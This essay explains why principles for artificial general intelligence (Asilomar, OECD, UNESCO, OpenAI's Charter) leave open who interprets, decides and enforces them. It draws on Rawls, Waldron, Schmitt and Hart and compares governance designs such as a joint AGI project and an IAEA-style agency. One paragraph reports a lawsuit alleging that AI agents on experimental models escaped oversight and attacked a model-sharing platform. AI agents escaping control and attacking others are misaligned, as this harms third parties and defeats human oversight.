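# Why principles for artificial general intelligence do not settle who should decide and enforce them

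## What do principles for advanced AI say, and what do they leave out?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes superintelligence as general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". Since the mid-2010s, governments, companies and research groups have published principles for such systems and for AI in general. These principles have much in common: AI should be safe, people at large should benefit from it, and its makers should answer for what it does. Few of the published documents name a body to apply those aims when parties disagree about a real system.

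AGI has no settled definition. The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine that reasoned better than anyone but could not do physical work could meet the second description and fail the first. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to AI companies, whose definitions tend to follow the strengths of their own models. Differing definitions also cause much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in a leading model in 2023, critics largely agreed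 with them about what the model did but disputed whether it counted as AGI.

A principle for advanced AI is a general statement of what AI or its makers should do or achieve, such as "AI should benefit all of humanity." An institution is a body or standing procedure with rules about who may make which decisions, such as a regulator, a court, a standards committee or a company's board. It has authority if others must follow its decisions, and legitimacy if it has a right to that authority and not merely the power to get its way. Enforcement means detecting when a rule is broken and imposing consequences. Stating a principle does not create an institution, give one authority or legitimacy, or provide a means of enforcement.

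Most published AI principles are soft law, meaning declarations, guidelines and recommendations without legal force. One example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. According to its notes, OECD Recommendations are "not legally binding", unlike OECD Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. Governments that adhere to a Recommendation still make a political commitment to do their best to implement it.

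### The 2019 count

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. About 88% of them had appeared after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, while universities, professional societies, charities and international bodies issued most of the rest. The United States and Britain produced 34 between them, and no African or South American country had a document of its own.

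The researchers sorted the wording of the documents under eleven headings. No heading covered all 84 documents, but five covered more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Beneficence, the promotion of good, appeared in 41, just under half. The best-known principle for AGI, "benefit everyone", falls under this heading.

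These counts record mentions, which are a weak form of agreement. A document counted under justice if it mentioned bias, access to AI or redress, so two documents could both count even if their recommendations differed. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed a lot on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues and actors they concern and how to put them into practice. The intended beneficiaries ranged from a company's customers to "humanity" and "all sentient creatures". Few documents defined responsibility, and those named as responsible included developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". The researchers also found no clear answer on which principle should take priority, how to resolve conflicts between principles, or "who should enforce ethical oversight on AI".

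The count of 84 documents is now out of date. Few of them concern AGI. Two that do are the OpenAI Charter and a list of principles from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Of the 84, 24 addressed only the issuer's own staff, members or similar insiders.

### Four texts and one disputed release

Suppose a company has trained a very capable model that helps laboratories design vaccines and could also help a malicious user design a pathogen. The company wants to release it, and a group of biologists objects. Both sides accept that AI should be safe and benefit everyone. Four questions then need an answer:

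- Who says what the principle means for this model?
- Who decides whether the release goes ahead?
- Who enforces the decision?
- Who can change the principle, or hear an appeal from the side that lost?

One group can interpret a principle while another decides what to do. For example, a national ethics council might publish the most respected interpretation of "benefit" but have no say over whether to release an AI system.

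Researchers developed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) at the Asilomar conference. The list has 23 principles and 5,720 signatures. The last principle, "Common Good", would permit superintelligence only if its makers followed moral aims that most people share and built it "for the benefit of all humanity", not for a single country or company. If the vaccine model were superintelligent, the company and the biologists could both quote this principle in good faith. The list assigns nobody to choose between their readings, stop the release or punish it, and has no procedure for amendment. It comes closest to naming an authority in principle 8, on AI in judicial decisions, which says "a competent human authority" should be able to audit the system's explanation.

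The OECD's accountability principle, number 1.5, is more exact about who carries the duty. It states that "AI actors", meaning those with an active role in a system's life from design to retirement, should be accountable for the system's proper functioning and for respecting the other principles. But accountability also requires someone who receives the account and can act on it, and the principle does not identify that party. The OECD's commentary, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, states that these actors "should be held accountable" without specifying by whom.

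The OECD partly answers two of the four questions. Its Digital Policy Committee writes practical guidance on the principles and reports on their implementation, and its Council, where the member governments are represented, revised the text in 2023 and again in 2024. But the guidance is general, and the biologists cannot bring the vaccine model before the committee for a ruling. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should provide information that would let people harmed by a system "challenge its output", but the principle does not specify where they would take the challenge.

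UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is the longest of the four texts and comes nearest to describing institutions. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and its member states apply the Recommendation voluntarily. Paragraphs 42 and 43, on accountability, assign ethical responsibility and liability to AI actors according to their role. They add that oversight, audit and similar mechanisms "should be developed", but don't specify by whom. Under paragraph 55, member states should create "strong enforcement mechanisms", which makes each government a kind of enforcer on its own territory, if it chooses to be. Under paragraph 57, governments and public authorities should themselves assess AI systems and prohibit uses that would violate human rights obligations. This procedure suits a ministry adopting software better than a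 company releasing a model.

Paragraph 38 even provides a form of appeal. A person whose rights an AI-based decision affects should be able to make submissions to "a designated staff member" of the company or public body, who could correct the decision. That is worth having, but the reviewer works for the organisation the complaint is about. When principles conflict, as safety and benefit do over the vaccine model, paragraph 11 calls for "a contextual assessment" and consultation with stakeholders, but does not say who should make the assessment.

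OpenAI's 2018 Charter states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must for a child who will inherit. A guardian can take that trustee to court on the child's behalf, but the Charter gives no one that role for humanity. Nor does it say who decides what counts as a benefit, so by default OpenAI judges whether it has kept its own promise. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. It does not say who would decide whether a rival is value-aligned, and it leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements".

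The Charter has no amendment rule either, and OpenAI's chief executive has since published new principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission but omits the fiduciary duty and the promise to assist a rival. Altman wants "key decisions about AI" to go through democratic processes but does not name one. He also promises openness about when, how and why the principles change, which implies that the company will be the one to change them.

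| Text | Who says what it means? | Who decides a case? | Who enforces? | Who can change it or hear an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, principle 23 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| OECD, principle 1.5 | Digital Policy Committee, in general guidance only | Empty | Empty | Change: the Council. Appeal: empty |
| UNESCO, paragraphs 42–43 and related passages | Empty | Public authorities, assessing systems themselves | Member states, voluntarily | Change: empty. Appeal: staff of the organisation concerned |
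| OpenAI, Charter | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Eleven of the sixteen cells are empty. No one listed in the column for deciding a case clearly has the power to rule on a private company's vaccine model. The filled cells mostly list governments and the OECD's Council and committee, which existed before the principles did. It would be unfair to call the empty cells drafting mistakes, because an open letter is not a statute and UNESCO had to leave room for every member state's constitution. Later practice has also added to what the OECD and UNESCO texts contain, including an OECD guide to due diligence for companies.

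### Underdetermination, vagueness and non-compliance

A set of principles leaves the choice of institution open when more than one institution would satisfy it and it gives no basis for choosing between them. UNESCO's paragraph 134 is a nearly explicit example. For monitoring and evaluation, states "may wish to consider" an ethics commission, an observatory, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) or several other arrangements. These differ greatly, and a government could choose any of them and be faithful to the text.

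OpenAI's history since the Charter is a second example. In October 2025 the company reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its non-profit parent. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) reviewed the plan, aiming to put the safety mission first and keep the non-profit in control, and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a committee of the non-profit's board can now stop the release of a new product. The campaign group Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), though it still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. One concession requires the corporation's directors to put the mission above shareholders' interests when making decisions about safety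 and security.

If the vaccine model were OpenAI's, a board committee would decide on it, under conditions that two state attorneys general negotiated. A reader of the Charter in 2018 could not have worked this out, because a federal regulator or an international agency would have fitted "benefits all of humanity" just as well.

Vague wording is a separate problem from a missing institution, but the two often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Principles 10 and 11 of the Asilomar list call for AI to align with human values. In a reply, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, a researcher complained of "much ambiguity" and asked how anyone is to balance the values of people who disagree. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such wording conceals political conflict.

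A principle can be fairly precise without settling who decides whether it has been met. OpenAI's Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for assisting a rival. That phrase specifies a probability and a deadline, but not whose estimate counts. The rival's engineers, OpenAI's board or an outside forecaster could each supply one. Conversely, a legislature could give one regulator sole power to ensure that AI is "fair" without ever defining fairness, which would settle who decides but leave the word vague.

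Non-compliance occurs when somebody ignores a rule that is clear enough. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight when testing such models, and then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the allegations are true, OpenAI broke a clear promise, and a California court can hear the case under the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance.

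These problems need different remedies. Better drafting can clarify a vague word, but it doesn't appoint a judge, and heavier fines require somebody with the power to impose them. Some work on AGI already treats choosing an institution as a separate task. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) put 22 questions to 55 experts and thought leaders. Under separate headings, it asked which values should guide AGI and what enforcement powers a United Nations convention would need. Bostrom and colleagues set out desirable properties for policy on superintelligence and left concrete options to "further work".

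People can agree on principles for advanced AI without agreeing on who should interpret them, decide disputed cases and enforce the results. Two people could read the four texts correctly and accept them fully, yet one could favour a national regulator and the other a treaty organisation. To choose between those bodies, they would need further reasons about what each can competently do and what gives it the right to bind others. "Institutional underdetermination" is a descriptive label for this situation, not the name of a school of thought in AI governance.

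## Why can a principle not settle who should apply it?

Philosophers of law and politics studied this question long before anyone wrote principles for AI, usually in the context of courts, states or economic systems. Much of their work also holds for AI, because the relationship between a principle and whoever applies it depends little on what the principle is about.

### A definition and a small example

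Let F be the set of feasible institutions for a task, meaning those that people could set up and run. Let P be a set of principles, and let S(P) be the members of F that satisfy every principle in P. The principles determine the choice of institution if S(P) has exactly one member, and underdetermine it if S(P) has more than one. If S(P) is empty, no feasible institution satisfies every principle, so somebody must drop a principle or invent another institution.

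Suppose only three bodies could rule on the release of the vaccine model: a national regulator, a treaty agency and a safety committee of the company's board, whose members hold company shares. The company and the biologists accept two principles. The safety principle bars anyone with a financial stake in a release from approving it. The benefit principle requires the deciding body to hear both the people who might gain from the model and those it might harm.

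| Body | Satisfies the safety principle? | Satisfies the benefit principle? | Member of S(P)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company committee | No | Yes | No |

The principles exclude the company's committee, but they do not settle the choice between the two remaining bodies. Adding a principle can only shrink S(P) or leave it unchanged. A rule that every decision must be made within thirty days might leave only the regulator, and a rule that every affected country must have a vote might leave only the treaty agency. Neither rule follows from safety or benefit, so people who prefer one body could argue for the rule that selects it.

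The answer also depends on which institutions are politically possible. If a treaty agency is not, only the regulator is left, but politics chose it as much as the principles did. To avoid ties by ranking the institutions, the principles would need a common scale, with some rate at which faster decisions make up for fewer countries having a say. "AI should be safe" and "AI should benefit everyone" contain no such rate.

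Principles can leave four gaps in settling who should apply them, and one dispute can involve all four. A selection gap exists when several institutions satisfy the principles. Even when only one does, the other three gaps can remain. In an allocation gap, no particular agent has the duty to act. In a disagreement gap, people dispute what the principles require, and therefore which institutions satisfy them. In a competence gap, a rule specifies how to decide a case but not who has the power to decide it.

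### Selection: Rawls's two economic systems

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known example of a selection gap. His principles of justice require equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and an economy whose inequalities benefit the worst-off group (the "difference principle"). In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he considered five economic systems. According to Martin O'Neill's *Social Justice and Economic Systems* (2022), Rawls thought only two of them, property-owning democracy and liberal socialism, could sustain a just society. In a property-owning democracy, productive assets are privately owned, but the law spreads ownership widely and limits how much advantage families can pass on. Under liberal socialism, society owns those assets and firms compete in markets, sometimes under managers elected by the workers.

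Rawls objected to ordinary welfare states because they leave a few people in control of the economy and much of political life, and to one-party central planning because it violates equal rights and liberties. In the notation above, F has five members and S(P) has two.

Scholars dispute how open Rawls left the choice. Some think he defended property-owning democracy all along, while others hold that the difference principle alone cannot choose even between that system and a welfare state. Martin O'Neill cites an argument by Schemmel that a radical Nordic-style welfare state could overcome Rawls's criticisms, which would bring S(P) up to three. O'Neill finds Rawls's list too short. He separates the question of who owns the productive assets from the question of who has a say within firms, which gives four egalitarian systems where Rawls had two, and he raises further questions about planning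 and the limits of markets. But he also argues that justice requires democracy at work, which would rule out two of the four. Rawls had raised the issue of worker-managed firms but wrote, "I have no idea of the answers".

So the size of S(P) depends partly on how finely someone divides the options. It also depends on facts, such as whether a generous welfare state can keep the rich from dominating politics. Better evidence about such facts could shrink S(P) without changing any principle.

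A tie matters little if the options would work much the same way in practice. Martin O'Neill suggests that Rawls's two systems could be hard to tell apart in practice if both spread control of the economy widely. For the vaccine model, the choice between the regulator and the treaty agency matters only if they would handle some releases differently, which seems likely because they would answer to different governments.

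The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1993) explains in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* that it may be impossible to judge whether a country's tax system is just without also looking at its property, education and welfare systems. By the same reasoning, a weak AI regulator might satisfy a safety principle only if strict liability laws are also in place. The members of F would then be whole packages of institutions, and there are many more possible packages than single institutions.

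### Allocation: duties that nobody in particular holds

Everyone can hold and comply with a duty not to release a dangerous model at the same time. But if a text requires models to be inspected without assigning the task, every ministry, laboratory and auditor can endorse the text and wait for another to start. UNESCO's call for oversight and audit mechanisms that "should be developed" doesn't say who should develop them.

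The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that duties to enforce rights must fall on specified agents. In *Agents of Justice* (2001), she considers reasons for and against treating states as the primary agents of justice, and stresses what other agents can contribute when states are weak. A government with no one able to test an advanced AI model could have such a duty but be unable to fulfil it. A university or a foreign agency might then have to do the testing.

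However, giving an organization a duty does not give it power. A charity could accept the job of monitoring AI companies, do it well and still have no way to stop a release.

### Disagreement: when people dispute justice itself

People who agreed completely about justice could still face gaps in selection and allocation, but Waldron's later work starts from disagreement. *Law and Disagreement* (1999) describes what he calls the "circumstances of politics", in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (Latham-Gambi, 2020) compares this with the role of scarcity in theories of justice. Nobody would need a fair way to share unlimited resources. In Waldron's view, political theory should not assume away disagreement, just as theories of justice do not assume away scarcity.

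The need for a decision matters as much as the disagreement. People can often leave a theoretical dispute unsettled, as Latham-Gambi points out, but they have to make a choice in a practical one. The company and the biologists could argue for years about the meaning of "benefit", but in the meantime the model is either released or withheld.

Waldron, in Latham-Gambi's account, objects that giving the decision to whichever body is most likely to get it right begs the question. People need a procedure because they disagree about what the right decision is, so they can't use the right decision to pick the procedure. Each side's choice of judge would depend on its view of the case. The company, convinced that release is right, would rate its own experts as the most reliable judges, while the biologists would rate a more cautious panel higher.

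Waldron therefore wants people to set aside their views on the issues when they design a procedure for deciding them, and he favours majority decision. Latham-Gambi suggests that this lets citizens who lose a vote still see themselves as members of a self-governing community, because nobody rigged the process against them.

The objection has limits, because some evidence about reliability doesn't depend on the disputed outcome. For example, both sides could agree that a body with no virologists would be a poor judge of the vaccine model, whichever way it ruled. Such agreement can remove some candidates from S(P), but it probably won't leave only one.

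A deeper problem concerns Waldron's own solution. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, attributes three claims to him:

- Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis beyond reasonable objection.
- No position on fairness, justice or legitimacy is beyond reasonable disagreement.
- Fair majority decisions have authority.

The first two claims together imply that no political authority is legitimate, which contradicts the last. Waldron replied to an earlier version of this criticism by applying the strict standard only to the duty to obey, not to the state's permission to use force. Estlund answers that the same dislike of unaccountable bosses supports applying the standard to both, and that Waldron has not explained why he exempts force. Estlund would instead limit the depth of disagreement and accept that some objections from sane, decent people are unreasonable.

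Estlund also doubts that fairness alone leads to majority rule. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies is fair to everyone, yet nobody thinks it is a good way to make laws. So disagreement gives people a reason to want a common procedure, but they need a value besides fairness to choose one, and they may disagree about that value too.

### Competence: Schmitt's observation without his sovereign

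The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt described the competence gap in *Political Theology*, first published in 1922. He argued that a legal rule determines how decisions should be made, "not who should decide" (Schmitt 1985, English translation of the 1934 edition). If no one has been given the power to decide, anyone can claim that the rule's content supports them. The company and the biologists are in roughly this position.

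Schmitt borrows an example from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The saddler's craft serves the rider's, but it doesn't follow that every saddler must obey every rider. Ranking activities does not rank the people who do them. A company could likewise declare that safety comes before benefit without giving its safety staff any power over its product managers.

Schmitt used the observation about rules to argue that every legal order rests on a sovereign, whom he defined as the person who decides when an emergency justifies suspending the law. He sided with the Nazis after Hitler took power in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* records that he defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Scholars still dispute how far his earlier theory contributed to his support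 for the Nazis.

It does not follow that applying rules requires a ruler above the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that modern legal systems contain rules of competence as well as rules of conduct, so the law itself can determine which court or official interprets a rule, even if people may then have to accept a final decision that is wrong. Schmitt answers that rules stop working in an extreme emergency and somebody must restore normality. But many Western democracies seem to have nobody who could successfully suspend the whole of the law, and it would be odd to deny that they have legal systems. Schmitt's argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that the content of a rule of conduct does not by itself determine who should judge how it applies.

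### Hart's two kinds of rule

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, gave a fuller account of the missing rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he imagines a society without a legislature, courts or officials. Its members would live only by primary rules, which are rules about what people must or must not do, such as bans on theft and violence. General social pressure would enforce them. Hart thinks this could work only in a small, close-knit community with shared beliefs and a stable environment.

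Anywhere else, such a society would have three problems. People unsure of the rules would have no authoritative text or official to consult. They could not change a rule deliberately and would have to wait for habits to shift. Disputes over whether someone had broken a rule could go on forever.

Secondary rules fix these defects. They are rules about the primary rules, and Hart describes three types:

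- A rule of recognition identifies which rules count as the group's rules, for instance those in a certain text or those that a parliament has enacted.
- Rules of change give someone the power to make new rules and repeal old ones.
- Rules of adjudication give someone the power to decide, with authority, whether a person has broken a rule, and set the procedure for doing so.

Most AI principles are primary rules, which tell people how to behave, such as "AI actors should be accountable" and "AI systems should not cause harm." "AI should benefit all of humanity" is looser, since it sets a goal without specifying conduct. There are some secondary rules. The OECD's Council can revise the OECD principles, and UNESCO's proposal that a "designated staff member" review complaints is a very modest form of adjudication. But there is no general rule of recognition, so a developer who found that two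 sets of principles conflicted would have no agreed way to tell which one prevailed.

AI principles may be even weaker than Hart's primary rules, which a community accepts and backs with real pressure. A company can sign a declaration and ignore it with few consequences. AI developers also compete across borders rather than forming a small, close-knit group, and the technology changes within months.

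Hart thinks that having no one with the authority to decide whether a rule has been broken is a much more serious defect than having no organised punishment, and that many societies fixed the first problem long before they centralised punishment. A tribunal could therefore be a considerable first step even without the power to fine. He also notes that a body with the power to rule on breaches inevitably shapes the rules themselves, because people treat its judgments as a guide. A panel that decided only whether individual AI systems could be released would, over time, come to interpret what "safe" means.

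### Could a principle simply name a body?

A statement of principles can name who decides. It could say, for example, "AI should be safe, and the national regulator shall decide whether a given model is safe." This refutes the sweeping claim that no statement of principles could settle who decides. But the second half of the sentence is a secondary rule that does not follow from the first half, and "the treaty agency shall decide" would have fitted just as well. Someone has to choose which body to name, on grounds other than the idea of safety.

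Someone also has to apply the naming clause to particular cases. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of Hart's book, observes that law refers mainly to classes of people, acts and things, so it works only if people can recognise particular cases as belonging to those classes. If the regulator has power over "models", someone must decide whether that covers a product built from several models, or an old model with a new tool attached. The regulator or a court could do this, but either way the question of who decides now arises about the naming clause itself.

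Finally, when a text names who should apply it, that choice binds only the people over whom its author has authority. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagined a group in Montana that sets up an institute to help philosophers, runs it fairly and then sends him a demand for dues. Waldron quotes his conclusion that people "cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just". An AI company could publish principles that name its own board as the judge of safety. Its employees might have to accept that, but the biologists would have no such reason to.

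### Where the chain of rules ends

If a rule names the regulator, another rule must give that rule its authority, and so on, apparently forever. *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the next chapter of Hart's book, follows such a chain to its end. A county council in Oxfordshire makes a by-law, which is valid because a minister's order gave the council power to make it. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister. The statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament (the monarch with both Houses) enacted it, and English courts treat such enactments as law.

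The chain stops at the ultimate rule of recognition, because no further rule makes it valid. Hart compares it to the metre bar in Paris, which was once the final test of every measurement in metres, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correctly a metre long. The ultimate rule of recognition is likewise neither valid nor invalid. It exists because courts, officials and private people use it to identify the law. The legal philosopher John Gardner adds, in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, that on Hart's view nobody ever enacts this rule. Officials, mainly judges, create it gradually through their own acts while believing they are only applying it.

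Hart's chain is about validity, but a dispute over interpretation can end in a similar way. If the regulator, a lower court and a supreme court read the regulator's powers differently, the dispute ends in practice when officials treat one reading as final, even if they think it is mistaken.

According to Hart, a legal system needs people in general to obey its rules of conduct, for whatever reason, and officials to accept its secondary rules as common standards and criticise colleagues who depart from them. Ordinary citizens need not know what the ultimate rule is. But if some judges accepted that rule and others saw nothing wrong in ignoring it, there would no longer be a single legal system.

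This explains why naming a body works in some texts and fails in others. A statute that names an AI regulator can draw on a practice that the country's courts already follow. The committee that can now stop a release at OpenAI gets its authority from the company's governing documents, which are backed by Delaware law and the courts that apply it. That authority extends to OpenAI but not to a rival laboratory in another country. A world AI court named in an open letter would have no authority until governments and judges began to treat its rulings as binding.

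Hart's stopping point is a fact about behaviour, and he recognises that it leaves open whether a system does more good than harm and whether anyone has a moral obligation to support it. What makes authority legitimate is also a separate question.

### Can being the obvious choice break a tie?

Waldron starts from the idea, which he takes from Rawls, that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to do so. Principles of justice need institutions to administer them, and people subject to such a principle must accept the institution's rulings on it. But suppose two rival organisations could each administer the same principle justly, perhaps while making incompatible demands. The duty to support just institutions doesn't determine which one people should support, so Waldron proposes a way to choose between them.

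Waldron's answer is salience, which means standing out as the obvious choice. A country can drive on the left or the right as long as everyone picks the same side, so anything that draws people to one side is a reason to choose it. Often it is enough that one organisation is already dominant and unchallenged. Where there are serious rivals, Waldron suggests supporting the more powerful or the more popular one.

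Salience matters only among bodies that have passed tests of justice and effectiveness. In the notation above, it can be a reason to pick one body in S(P) over another, but not to pick a body outside S(P). The company's committee, for example, would be ineligible if it breached the safety principle, even if it were the best-known judge of the vaccine model.

Choosing the most obvious body is a useful tie-breaker because it needs no new principle and favours bodies that already have staff and a following. But it works best when each side would rather have any of the candidate bodies than none. Suppose the company values the regulator at 3, the treaty agency at 1 and having no common judge at 0, while the biologists value them at 1, 3 and 0. They prefer different bodies, but both would rather have either one than no judge. If the regulator is the obvious choice, both have a reason to accept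 it.

Now suppose the biologists think the regulator is too close to the industry and value it as a judge at −1, so they would rather have no common judge. The regulator's prominence gives them no reason to change their minds. The company may want agreement even less, because without a common judge it can release the model. In many AI disputes, one party already controls the outcome, so it does not need a shared rule as two drivers on a road do. Waldron himself warns against treating every question of justice as a coordination problem.

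Waldron would also reply that the duty to support a just and effective institution doesn't depend on what either side prefers. He answers Simmons that the philosophers' institute may run its affairs fairly, but justice doesn't require anyone to help philosophers. If the institute had instead been the only effective organisation giving homeless people what justice entitled them to, Waldron thinks strangers might indeed owe it money. Applied to AI, this implies that a single effective body that prevented disastrous releases might bind companies that had never agreed to it.

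Critics doubt that Waldron's argument supports that conclusion. Pomona College's *Obey the Just States?*, a set of course notes, suggests that Simmons could call the argument circular, since states make many of the principles they then claim authority to administer. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* argues that his account does not explain why people owe special allegiance to their own state, and needs a theory of fairness to support its distinction between insiders and outsiders.

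That distinction causes particular difficulty for AGI. Waldron's insiders are the people whose claims an institution exists to settle, while outsiders need only refrain from undermining it. The division makes sense for principles that cover a limited group, such as taxpayers in New Zealand, and Waldron starts with such groups because he thinks conflicts between neighbours are the most urgent. But the principle "AI should benefit all of humanity" covers everyone. If a national regulator applied it to the vaccine model, people abroad would have claims under the principle but no standing before the regulator. Waldron concedes that outsiders may sometimes justly demand to become insiders, as when a Bangladeshi seeks global redistribution. Even if the regulator were the obvious judge for everyone in its own country, people elsewhere could fairly ask why it should decide for them.

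## How many different institutions would satisfy the same principles?

Bostrom and colleagues wrote the fullest list of principles in their paper on superintelligence, first drafted in 2016. The list has twelve aims, compared with two principles in the vaccine example, and some of them concern the process of governing itself. It narrows the choice of institution but does not settle who should decide, because at least four quite different designs could meet its main requirements.

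### Twelve aims for a world with superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues begin with whatever the reader already cares about and ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the reader's priorities. They do this without defending a moral theory or assuming one for the sake of argument. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow at every point. Here the points are political outlooks, and each arrow shows which way someone with that outlook should move.

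Suppose a reader gives economic equality an importance of X today. In the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, the reader should instead give it f_Y(X). In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount, such as f_Y(X) = X + 3. A socialist would then move from 7 to 10 and a libertarian from 2 to 5, so they would still be five points apart. The method can therefore appeal to people with very different politics, but it leaves their original disagreements in place, including any about who should govern.

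The twelve aims fall into four groups:

- Efficiency covers fast progress, AI safety, the avoidance of chaos, and "conditional stabilization", which means taking drastic steps such as worldwide surveillance if nothing less would prevent a catastrophe.
- Allocation covers a share of the benefits for everyone, support for any widely acceptable cause that costs very little, and enough continuity to stop wealth and power from shifting more than necessary.
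- Population covers the treatment of digital minds and the creation of new ones, since software with a vote could copy itself to win elections.
- Process covers wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, and the ability to adapt.

The argument for sharing the benefits of superintelligence is that everyone would be exposed to its risks. These would reach even a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she also receive some of the gains. Economic growth could make this cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. In such a world, they argue, it matters more that the rich give something than how much they give.

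The process group comes closest to describing an institution. It requires "some agency (individual or collective, centralized or distributed)" to govern the transition wisely. That wording would cover a single ruler, a world regulator or a network of national ones. Bostrom and colleagues add that concrete proposals would probably need to be tailored to particular actors, whose resources and political constraints differ.

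Four of the twelve aims make a useful test for rival designs:

- Safety requires techniques that keep superintelligent AI behaving as intended, and conditions that encourage developers to use them and be cautious.
- Universal benefit requires that everyone exposed to the risk gets some share of the gains.
- Speed and decisiveness requires a capacity for fast decisions that take effect worldwide, or else a capacity to slow AI development until slower decision-making can keep up.
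- Adaptability requires that people can change rules, laws and norms to fit new circumstances.

The two halves of the speed requirement suit different institutions. A powerful central project might satisfy the first, while an inspectorate that takes months to make each decision could satisfy the second if it can make developers wait.

### Five designs

Several governments could build AGI together in one project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would pool money, chips, energy and researchers. Belfield argues that a clear lead over rivals would give the project time for testing, and that a leader who had to persuade allies could not easily start something reckless in secret. But Belfield expects the US government to consult its allies and then make the final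 decisions itself.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and gave members influence roughly in proportion to their investment. The United States would own 52% of the AGI project, the other founding members would share 15%, all countries in good standing would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to ownership. Ordinary decisions would need a majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, and the United States would have just enough votes, 67%, if all the other founders joined it.

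The main objection to a single project is the power it would have. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global project could become powerful compared with any single member country, and that creating it might take unprecedented coordination. If progress were fast enough, whichever project reached AGI first could determine the world's future, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends special internal audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, and a plan for dealing with an attempted power grab inside the project. These precautions seem sensible, but internal auditors might depend on the leaders they are supposed to check.

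An international agency could instead leave development to others and control who may do it. In Belfield's version, which borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, national regulators would assess large training runs beforehand and test models before release. The agency would set safeguards, certify each country's system and eventually inspect data centres. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks this threat would work because many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item under international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The agency would also promote research and share benefits.

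*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes another agency, supported jointly by the United Nations, a professional body for engineers, governments and companies. It lists ten challenges for its own plan, including centralised power and resistance from the private sector. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the broader objections that AI develops faster than institutions respond, and that countries do not agree about its risks as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield accepts that building these institutions could take years or decades. The chip threat also depends on progress continuing to require ever more computing power, and Belfield concedes that much better algorithms would weaken the case.

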